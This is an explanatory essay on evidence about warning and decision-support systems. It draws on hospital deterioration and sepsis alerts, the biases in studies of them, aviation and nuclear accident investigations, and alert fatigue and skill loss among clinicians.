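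Crashes into terrain have not stopped, however. In 2010 an Airbus flew into hills near Islamabad, killing 152 people, although the system had repeatedly sounded a "pull up" warning.

Nobody ran a trial of these systems. Over the same years, satellite navigation made it harder to get lost, more airports offered guidance on the correct descent path, and airlines trained crews to avoid this type of accident, so we can't tell from the accident record how many crashes the warnings prevented. But the type of accident the warnings target declined especially sharply, which is better evidence that they helped than a fall in accidents of all kinds would be.

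### One hospital score and two comparisons

The Epic Deterioration Index is a score from 0 to 100 that estimates the risk that a hospital patient will soon get much worse. Hundreds of hospitals use the index, which comes with Epic, one of the most widely used electronic record systems in America. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 measurements, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. Two studies of the index's effect on patients used very different comparisons.

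Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied 9,938 patients in four units at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the doctor and prompted them to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes, but they did not have to take any particular action. In an earlier check at the hospital, alerts at this threshold were right only about a fifth of the time and caught about a fifth of the patients who got worse.

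A patient whose highest score is 64.9 is nearly the same as one whose highest score is 65.1, but only the second triggers an alert. Because of this similarity, Gallo and colleagues could imitate a trial by comparing patients on either side of the threshold. They took the 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of it, fitted a line to the escalation rate on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at 65. An escalation was a call to the rapid response team (specialists who come to the bedside in an emergency), a move to intensive care, or a cardiac arrest. At the threshold, escalations were 10.4 percentage points less common with the alert (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

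This method depends on three assumptions:

- Staff don't push scores to one side of the threshold. This would be hard to do with 31 measurements, and the scores did not bunch up on either side.
- Patients just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike. Their ages and other illnesses showed no jump at 65.
- The alert doesn't change the patient's highest score. If prompt treatment stopped a score at 66 that would have reached 75, a sicker patient would end up close to the threshold. Gallo and colleagues expect this to hide some of the benefit.

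They also repeated the analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated but not shown to staff. They found no significant jump at 65, which is consistent with the alert having caused the difference.

This is a strong design for a study without randomisation, but the result is fragile because the confidence interval included zero when the researchers added patients more than nine points from the threshold. The estimate for deaths was 0.4 points lower with the alert, with an interval from 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher. The result also applies only to patients near the threshold. Staff may already have noticed patients with much higher scores.

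The choice of outcome is also a problem. If the alert led the nurse and doctor to meet and they then felt no need to call the rapid response team, the study counted one fewer escalation, whether or not the patient was better off.

The second study compared patients before and after 11 hospitals in New Jersey introduced the score. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which runs the hospitals, reports that mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Here the alert went straight to the rapid response team's phones when a score passed 60, according to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026). To limit alert fatigue, the software suppressed alerts for patients who were already receiving intensive or comfort care, or who had triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

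The share of high-risk patients whom the team attended rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly. RWJBarnabas Health treats the extra visits as a sign that the system worked, whereas Stanford would have counted each one as a failure.

A before-and-after comparison measures the new system's effect only if mortality would otherwise have stayed the same, apart from changes the researchers adjusted for. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment, so the later patients were probably somewhat less ill to begin with. An 18% reduction in the odds would lower mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, a fall of 3.3 percentage points instead of the raw 4.5.

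AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* reports that the same health system also introduced a sepsis alert and began to review patients' deaths to learn from them. Both could save lives without the deterioration score. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the rapid response teams. The study can't separate the effect of linking the score to those messages from the effects of everything else, although Pennic writes that it "proved" the value of that link.

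The definition of a high-risk patient could also have affected the result. The score uses nurses' assessments, so if staff began to record more of them, more patients might pass 60, including some who were not very ill. Suppose 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients die before the change. If 231 also die afterwards, but another 242 patients now count as high-risk and all survive, mortality falls from 23.1% to 18.6% even though no additional lives were saved. Adjusting for risk should remove some of this effect, but probably not all.

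The two studies' results on deaths are compatible, because the Stanford interval includes a fall of 3.3 or even 4.5 points. The Stanford study had too few patients to measure an effect on deaths. The New Jersey study had enough, but its comparison was weaker than Stanford's. Randomised trials of other ward warnings have had mixed results, so they don't provide much support for either study.

### Comparing answered and unanswered alerts

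To find out whether acting on an alert helps, some researchers give every patient the same system and compare patients whose alerts staff answered with patients whose alerts staff did not answer. This comparison can show a benefit even if the alert does nothing.

Suppose an alert sounds for 200 patients with sepsis and has no effect on their care. For 100 of them, the doctor already suspects sepsis and has begun tests, and 10% die. For the other 100, nobody suspects it yet, and 20% die because treatment starts later. Doctors quickly confirm an alert that fits what they already think, so they answer 80 alerts in the first group and 40 in the second.

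| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert answered promptly | 120 | 16 | 13.3% |
| Alert not answered promptly | 80 | 14 | 17.5% |

The alert appears to reduce mortality by about four points, but it has only sorted patients by how much their doctors already knew.

This is the main dispute about TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes its use across five hospitals, where it screened 469,419 visits and gave 31,591 alerts. It caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, a high share for a ward warning. At clinicians' request, one hospital's version waited for a sign of organ damage before alerting. Waiting makes false alarms less likely but gives doctors more time to suspect sepsis on their own.

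In a 2022 *Nature Medicine* paper, the system's developers compared 4,220 sepsis patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours with 2,657 whose alerts they did not confirm in that time. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group.

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, tested how easily such a gap can arise. They assigned each past emergency patient from two health systems an imaginary alert at a random time. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. The researchers put 60% of the patients who already had a raised lactate result into an "answered" group and everyone else into the other group. Mortality was 3.3% against 6.4% in one health system and 3.6% against 5.1% in the other. The imaginary alerts could not have saved anyone, and the association disappeared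 when the researchers adjusted for whether patients had had the test.

The system's developers, Adams, Henry and Saria (2022), replied in *Addressing the ‘coin flip model’ and the role of ‘process of care’*, arguing that clinicians would not respond to random alerts in this way. Before the real alerts, clinicians had already ordered blood cultures for 70.1% of patients in the group with prompt confirmation and 51.4% of the others. They had ordered lactate tests for 73.6% and 64.6%, respectively. Further adjusting for these orders and for how busy the unit was reduced the difference in mortality from 3.3 to 2.7 percentage points (confidence interval 1.1 to 4.5).

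Both sides have a point. The method can produce a large gap even when alerts are random, but the random alerts exaggerate how strongly earlier tests influenced the real responses. However, orders reveal only part of what a doctor suspects. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure suspicion directly, so the remaining 2.7 points could be a real benefit, leftover bias or some of each. Both groups include members with ties to companies in this field. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded Healcisio, and Saria is affiliated with Bayesian Health.

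### Eight cardiac arrests in Korea

A second bias comes from patients who get worse too fast for anyone to respond, because their alerts count as unanswered. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* covers 2,906 hospital stays in 2023 in which the DeepCARS software gave an alert. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of them, and 15 of these patients (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest on the ward. In the other 1,497 stays, 31 patients (2.07%) had one.

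Eight such arrests, out of the 31, could explain the whole result. Moving them to the answered group would make the two groups' arrest rates almost equal, at 1.6% and 1.5% of patients.

The survival curves have the same problem. The researchers measured survival from the time staff responded for answered alerts, but from the time the alert sounded for unanswered ones. Patients whose alerts were answered had therefore already survived the wait for a response, while the curve for the other patients included the dangerous first hours.

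Arrests and deaths were also about ten times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within four. Faster responses may save lives, but slow responses could also be a sign of a short-staffed ward. The rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., and many patients in the unanswered group had arrived outside those hours. However, patients with answered alerts had slightly worse vital signs when the alert sounded, which would make the benefit of answering look smaller.

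*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) made a fairer comparison for the same software by including every patient, whether or not anyone answered the alert. It covered 164,761 admissions from before and after three smaller Korean hospitals introduced the software. None of the hospitals had a rapid response team, and staff did not have to respond to alerts. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% (confidence interval 4% to 35%) and deaths in hospital fell by 15% (10% to 21%).

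The first study's adjusted reduction in arrests was 46%, but that figure covers only patients whose alerts staff answered. If those responses caused the reduction, they prevented about 13 of the 83 arrests that would otherwise have happened across all the hospital's wards, or about 15%. The two results are therefore closer than they seem.

The agreement is only partly reassuring, because the second study also has weaknesses. Its main analysis did not adjust for changes over the years, and a walkout by junior doctors in 2024 disrupted Korean hospitals for much of the period when the software was in use. When the researchers matched patients from the same hospital and year, deaths were still significantly lower, but the estimate for arrests ranged from a 60% reduction to a 32% increase.

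Prevented cardiac arrests on the wards are also too few to explain the fall in deaths. Arrests fell by about three per 10,000 admissions, but deaths fell by at least six per 10,000, because all deaths fell by 15% and deaths among patients with sepsis alone had been about 42 per 10,000. The software may have helped patients who would have died without a cardiac arrest on the ward, or something else in the hospitals may have improved at the same time. Several employees of VUNO, which makes the software, worked on both studies.

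## What accident investigations show

Trials and crash statistics show how often a form of support helps, but rarely why it failed in a particular case. Official investigators study a single disaster, using recordings, wreckage and interviews to reconstruct what each person saw and heard, often second by second. The systems in the six cases below followed fixed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data, so the cases are better evidence of how people cope with faulty or confusing support than of the mistakes AI tends to make.

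### A light that showed a command

On 28 March 1979, a pump failure at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania raised the pressure in the reactor's cooling system. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but stuck open when the pressure fell. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the control room's indicator light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators believed that the valve had closed. Marsh (2023) reports in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown* that it kept discharging for more than two hours. Part of the reactor core melted, though the accident killed nobody.

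The light gave operators feedback on the command sent to the valve, not on the valve's actual position. Such feedback is right while everything works, so operators learn to trust it, but it is wrong when the valve fails to respond. A sensor on the valve would have revealed the fault, and American regulators later required plants to show the real position of such valves. A hospital pump has the same weakness if it displays the dose a nurse has set whether or not the drug is reaching the patient.

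The operators also made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling, because a gauge indicated that the system held too much water. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the damage would have been slight if they had left the cooling on. But it rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause, since several other things had contributed to the operators' confusion. A display of the balance between water entering and leaving, of the kind Vicente and Rasmussen later proposed, might have shown them that the system was losing water.

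### Many warnings from one fault

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident at Three Mile Island, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two hours behind. A shift supervisor told the Kemeny Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. With that many lit on an ordinary day, an operator can't easily tell which new alarms matter.

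Alarm floods happen because designers usually give each measurement its own alarm, and one fault can disturb dozens of measurements. Even when every alarm is correct, the operators still have to work out which fault caused them.

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft faced fewer warnings but had less chance of working out how they were connected. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. At such an angle an aircraft can stall, meaning its wings lose most of their lift. When the sensor failed on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, messages warned that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft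 crashed, killing 189 people.

None of the warnings named the failed sensor or MCAS, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The crew therefore had to diagnose a function they didn't know existed while a stall warning prompted them to do the opposite of what the situation required.

After the crash, Boeing and the American regulator described the symptoms to pilots and told them to switch off the motor that moved the tail surface. An Ethiopian Airlines crew did this in March 2019, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the surface by hand. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Knowing more about MCAS was evidently not enough when several things were going wrong at high speed.

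American investigators later found that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when the tail surface moved by itself, but without the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off. Pilots who handle a single warning well in a simulator may find it much harder to handle when four others go off at the same time.

### A stall warning that stopped and came back

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the Airbus stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling.

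The warning depends on small vanes that measure the angle of the airflow. These vanes are unreliable when hardly any air flows past them, so the designers made the computers reject the angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. That rule is sensible on the ground, but this aircraft was falling so steeply, with its nose so high, that the measured speed dropped below the limit in flight and the warning stopped.

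To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose. When the crew lowered it, the measured speed rose above 60 knots, the computers again treated the angle-of-attack readings as valid, and the stall warning came back. When they pulled the nose up, the warning stopped. The warning therefore appeared to signal that lowering the nose was wrong and raising it was right. All 228 people on board died, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

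Investigators can't tell how much this reversal influenced the pilots, because the crew never mentioned the stall warning on the voice recording. The pilots had also failed to respond to the warning during the 54 seconds when it worked properly. French investigators recommended a review of how the warning behaves at very low measured speeds, and a display of the angle of attack.

### A minute to reject a classification

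Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them as aircraft or missiles. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, because its descent matched very broad criteria. The Tornado also gave no valid answer to the battery's electronic identification request, probably because its equipment had failed. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18. The two incidents killed three airmen.

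In the Tornado case, the crew on the ground decided to fire, but they had about a minute to do so and believed the missile was coming for them. They had trained to react quickly and to trust the system. Their full communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they had poor access to the wider picture of friendly aircraft. They had almost no evidence beyond what the software already had, so their formal power to refuse did little to protect the Tornado.

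Most reports were likely to be false because the danger was rare, as with alarms on a hospital ward. Allied aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions, while Iraq's air force didn't fly at all. The crew couldn't know that Iraqi aircraft would stay on the ground, but the commanders who chose the criteria could have allowed for how many friendly aircraft were flying.

### How two aircraft coordinate their escape

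At Überlingen in southern Germany, the crew rejected advice that was right. The advice came from TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works without any help from the ground. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, describes how it operates at cruising altitude:

1. The computer on board sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It works out their distance and direction from the replies.
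2. Every second, it projects the flight paths forward and estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest.
3. At 48 seconds, a voice says "traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft but don't change course.
4. At 35 seconds, the computers on the two aircraft coordinate their advice, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". This is called a resolution advisory.
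5. The pilots switch off the autopilot and begin to climb or descend within five seconds.

A resolution advisory resembles a suggestion because the pilots carry it out, but it works only if neither crew does the opposite of what it advises. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
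|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

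All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Boeing's crew had followed TCAS, and the Tupolev's crew had followed the controller.

Either source of advice could probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it, and if the Tupolev had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. TCAS can reverse its advice when a crew does the opposite, but only if the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending almost side by side, so they never met that condition.

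### Why the crew followed the controller

The Zurich controller was alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and was busy with a third aircraft. Maintenance had removed the visual collision warning from the radar screen and put the main telephone system out of use. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich eleven times without success. The Zurich controller could not see what TCAS had advised, because the system did not send its advice to the ground.

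The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend seven seconds before the TCAS advisory to climb, and they had already begun descending when it came. The copilot pointed out the advisory, but the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction and gave the wrong position for the other aircraft, so the instructor looked for it on the wrong side. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller's first instruction had not come before the advisory.

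The crew's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. The pilots had studied TCAS in class and on board, but they had never practised with it in a simulator.

Most importantly, the crew either did not know or did not take into account that an advisory to climb meant the other aircraft was very probably receiving one to descend. The controller's instruction was not coordinated with the other aircraft in this way, so the advisory should have taken priority, even though the controller was a person with authority and a radar screen.

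### The rule that followed

International rules had been ambiguous. A few weeks after the collision, ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reminded governments that it had instructed pilots in its 1997 training guidance to follow the advisory in a conflict. But its main operating procedures still left the choice of action to the pilots' best judgement.

These procedures changed in November 2003 (Flight Safety Foundation, 2004). Under the new wording (ICAO, 2003), pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Warnings of a stall, dangerous wind shear or approaching terrain take precedence over TCAS. Pilots therefore no longer have to decide in half a minute whether to trust TCAS or the controller more.

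A near-collision over Japan in January 2001, which injured passengers and crew, also contributed to the change. As at Überlingen, a controller's instruction conflicted with the advisory, and a crew flew against the advisory. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) attributes the review to the Japanese report on this incident, published eleven days after the Überlingen crash.

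### Advice that stops near the ground

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The jet's collision avoidance system (TCAS) worked as designed but never advised the crew to climb or descend. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), establishes which alerts sounded and uses simulations to estimate what other equipment would have added.

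| Seconds before the collision | Alert | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 59 and 35 | Spoken alerts with the helicopter's position | Simulated only, as the jet lacked the equipment |
| 48 | Traffic alert on the helicopter pilots' tablets | Pilots probably didn't see it and couldn't have heard it |
| About 28 | "Traffic, traffic" from a newer system, ACAS Xa | Simulated only |
| 26 | Conflict alert in the control tower | The controller asked the helicopter if it had the jet in sight |
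| About 20 | "Traffic, traffic" in the jet | The crew didn't mention it |
| Never | Advice to climb or descend | TCAS blocks it below 900 feet during descent |

The jet's crew were making a demanding night approach and had trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic alert alone. The alert, "Traffic, traffic", didn't include the helicopter's position, so they would have had to find it on a cockpit display and then search for it against the city lights. They saw it about one second before impact. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported having traffic in sight, but the NTSB concluded that the helicopter's crew had not positively identified the jet.

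Better traffic information would have alerted the jet's crew earlier and told them where to search for the helicopter, though nobody can say whether they would have spotted it. In the simulation, the first spoken alert was "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending", about 40 seconds before the alert they actually received. A display with arrows for direction of travel could also have shown that the helicopter was approaching, which TCAS symbols don't show at a glance.

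Designers blocked the advice at low altitude because aircraft waiting on the ground used to trigger false alarms in aircraft about to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, but the limits stayed the same. When the NTSB simulated ACAS Xa with advice allowed down to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. This figure depends on pilots obeying the advice, as the airline had trained its crews to do. It does not show how many unnecessary manoeuvres a lower limit would cause close to the ground, so the NTSB recommended that the regulator study the change first.

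ACAS Xa uses probabilistic models and machine-learning-based methods in place of fixed rules. Simulations cited in the report suggest it improves safety by 20% with 65% fewer alerts than TCAS, but no airline was using it when the NTSB finished its work. Its better algorithm would not have helped this crew, because the existing altitude limits would still have blocked the advice they needed.

The missing alerts contributed to the accident, but the NTSB put more weight on a helicopter route that ran too close to the approach path and on the heavy use of visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye.

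### How the failures compare

| Accident | What people received | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | A light showing a command, and over 100 alarms | The valve's real position |
| Überlingen | Opposite advice from two sources | A clear rule on which to follow |
| Patriot | A wrong classification | Time and independent evidence |
| Air France 447 | A stall warning that stopped during the stall | A steady sign that the stall continued |
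| Boeing 737 MAX | Several warnings at once | The common cause |
| Washington | "Traffic, traffic" | The helicopter's position and advice on how to avoid it |

In most of these cases, the equipment supporting the crew worked as specified. The light at Three Mile Island correctly showed the signal, the Air France computers applied the 60-knot rule, and TCAS kept to its altitude limit over the Potomac. Testing each device against its specification would not have found these faults, because the specifications did not cover the situations that occurred.

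The accidents also give no general reason to trust machines more or less. The Patriot crew followed a wrong classification, as many participants in laboratory experiments follow wrong suggestions, while the Tupolev's crew overruled correct advice. Telling all operators to be more sceptical might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped at Überlingen. It makes more sense to decide in advance which source takes priority in a given situation, based on which has the better information.

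The absence of a warning did not prove safety in the accidents over the Atlantic and the Potomac, just as it doesn't on a hospital ward. In the Potomac accident, near Washington, the collision avoidance system (TCAS) did not advise the crew to climb or descend, but the helicopter was still a danger. TCAS shows a small text message when it can give only traffic alerts, but a crew landing at night has little time to read it.

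### The cases investigators don't see

Suppose crews receive good advice to climb or descend 1,000 times and follow it 990 times. In the ten cases where they don't follow it, luck prevents nine collisions and the tenth case ends in an accident. From that accident alone, investigators can't tell that crews follow the advice 99% of the time, or how many of the 990 encounters would have ended in a collision without it.

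EUROCONTROL (2007), the European air traffic organisation, describes an encounter in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to climb immediately, while TCAS advised its crew to descend and the crew of an Airbus A320 to climb. Both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed safely, 1,080 feet apart vertically and 1.6 nautical miles apart horizontally. The conflicting advice was much like that at Überlingen, but this encounter led to a bulletin for pilots instead of a major inquiry. ICAO also says that monitoring has found numerous real events in which TCAS improved safety.

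On the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before the crash, a different crew met the same sensor fault, switched off the motor that moved the tail surface, and landed safely. If investigators had studied that flight in time, they might have found the danger and a way to survive it.

Records of close calls can fill part of this gap. Ground receivers picked up about 15 resolution advisories a month within ten nautical miles of the Washington airport between April 2023 and March 2025. Radar data from 2018 to 2025 showed helicopters on two of the local routes passing within 500 feet of airliners between five and six times a month. The regulator had much of this evidence before the collision but did not recognise the risk. The NTSB has asked it to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. Researchers could then count the warnings that were followed by a safe landing, as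 well as the one that was followed by the collision.

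## How people change with long use

People may change how they work as they use the same equipment for years. Nurses may stop answering an alarm that is often wrong, and doctors may learn which of an algorithm's answers to distrust. Both may lose skills they no longer practise. An accident report reconstructs only a few minutes of this work, and a trial that lasts an hour or a few weeks can miss all of these changes.

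### Four effects of one tool

Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects by asking, for each decision, whether the person used the tool for all earlier cases and whether they have it for this one. Y(past, now) is the average result, where 1 means "with the tool" and 0 means "without it". The invented figures below are the number of correct diagnoses per 100 patients after a year.

| Earlier patients | Today's patients | Correct diagnoses |
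|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | Without the tool | Y(0,0) = 70 |
| Without the tool | With the tool | Y(0,1) = 80 |
| With the tool | With the tool | Y(1,1) = 74 |
| With the tool | Without the tool | Y(1,0) = 65 |

The four effects are differences between these figures:

- The overall effect, τ = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), compares always having the tool with never having it. Here it is +4.
- The effect at first exposure, δ = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), is what the tool does for someone who has never used it before. Here it is +10.
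- The habituation effect, Δ = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), is the difference that earlier use makes to someone who has the tool now. Here it is −6.
- The skilling effect, λ = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), is the difference that earlier use makes to someone who has just lost the tool. Here it is −5.

The overall effect is the sum of the effect at first exposure and the habituation effect (τ = δ + Δ). A short trial with new users would show a gain of 10, though the lasting gain is only 4. A trial among experienced users can also mislead. If a hospital switched the tool off for some patients after a year, it would compare 74 with 65 and report a gain of 9, because its doctors have become worse at working unaided.

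The tool in this example is still worth having. Even if it were out of order for four patients in ten, the doctors would average slightly more than 70 correct diagnoses. But patients who came in during a breakdown would be worse off than if the hospital had never bought it.

A tool's benefit can shrink over time for reasons other than habituation. Junior doctors learn from experience whether or not they have the tool, so it may offer less to a first-time user in December than in January. When habituation does reduce the benefit, researchers can't tell why from the numbers. Doctors may have begun to accept everything the tool suggests or to ignore it, and these problems need opposite remedies. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users to find out which has happened.

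### A trial with staggered starts and stops

Only 51 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review dealt with adaptation, although every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once. Three quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and in a typical trial each person made 28 decisions. An AI tool screened the papers and one researcher corrected its work, so the count may be slightly off.

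Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects with a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly assigns people to different start and stop dates. A three-month version would look like this:

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Never | None | None | None |
| Starts in month 2 | None | Tool | Tool |
| Starts in month 3 | None | None | Tool |
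| Stops in month 2 | Tool | None | None |
| Stops in month 3 | Tool | Tool | None |

Compared with the "never" group in month 3, the "always" group shows the overall effect, people who have just started show the effect at first exposure, and people who have just stopped show the skilling effect. Comparing the "always" group with people who have just started shows habituation.

The design needs many decision-makers because each comparison uses only some of the groups. In simulations where automation bias built up strongly, the design needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each decision did. When the bias built up more weakly, it needed about 830. The typical trial in the review had 89. The design also assumes that the software stays the same and that colleagues don't influence each other, which is doubtful on a hospital ward.

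### How often people override warnings

Doctors override most warnings about prescriptions. Weingart, Toth and colleagues found in *Physicians' Decisions to Override Computerized Drug Alerts in Primary Care* (2003) that doctors overrode 91% of drug-allergy alerts and 89% of alerts about serious drug interactions. A high override rate can have causes other than alert fatigue. Reviewers judged more than a third of the alerts inappropriate, and doctors were far more likely to override an alert when they were renewing a prescription the patient already took.

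In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians over three and a half years. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that clinicians accepted fewer reminders because they had too many to deal with at once, not because months of exposure had worn them down.

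Something similar may happen within a day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, about half of them with software that marks possible polyps. With the software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 49.9% of patients in their first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without it, the rate stayed near 40% all day. The software's whole benefit seems to have disappeared after the third procedure. But the study did not randomise the order of patients, so later patients may have differed.

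How people respond to alarms depends on the alarms' accuracy as well as their number. In a laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, about nine in ten people matched the share of alarms they answered roughly to the share that were true. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell which alarms are true. The invented ward alarm from the discussion of theory is right 14% of the time. A nurse who answered a random 14% of its warnings would reach only about two of the 16 patients it had correctly identified.

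Nurses respond more slowly after many alarms that need no action. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. On the ordinary ward, 99% of the alarms about patients' condition needed no action. The more such alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. A busy shift could cause both more alarms and slower responses, so the alarms may explain only part of the delay.

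### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false alerts. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts from five American control centres, each warning that two aircraft might come too close. About 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or responded more slowly.

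One likely reason is that the controllers were already watching the aircraft on radar. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, and they could check an alert at a glance. A nurse with eight patients has to walk to a bedside to check one. More than half of the controllers' alerts were also correct, compared with one in a hundred on the children's ward. If these are the reasons, designers could reduce alert fatigue by making warnings easier to check as well as more accurate.

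The controllers' record is limited evidence because it compares centres and doesn't follow the same controllers from their first alert onwards. With fewer than 500 alerts, it could also have missed a small rise in the number of true alerts that controllers ignored.

### Unaided colonoscopy after AI arrived in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that suggestions can erode skill. Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software at the end of 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed the procedures in both periods.

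| | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Doctors using AI found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before they started using it, although the last two rows alone would suggest that AI helped. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suspect that some randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials may have performed worse than usual when the software was off.

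Several other changes could explain the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), says the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they changed their habits instead.

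Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The fall was also largest in the centres that started with the highest rates. Some of those high rates were probably due to chance and would have dropped anyway.

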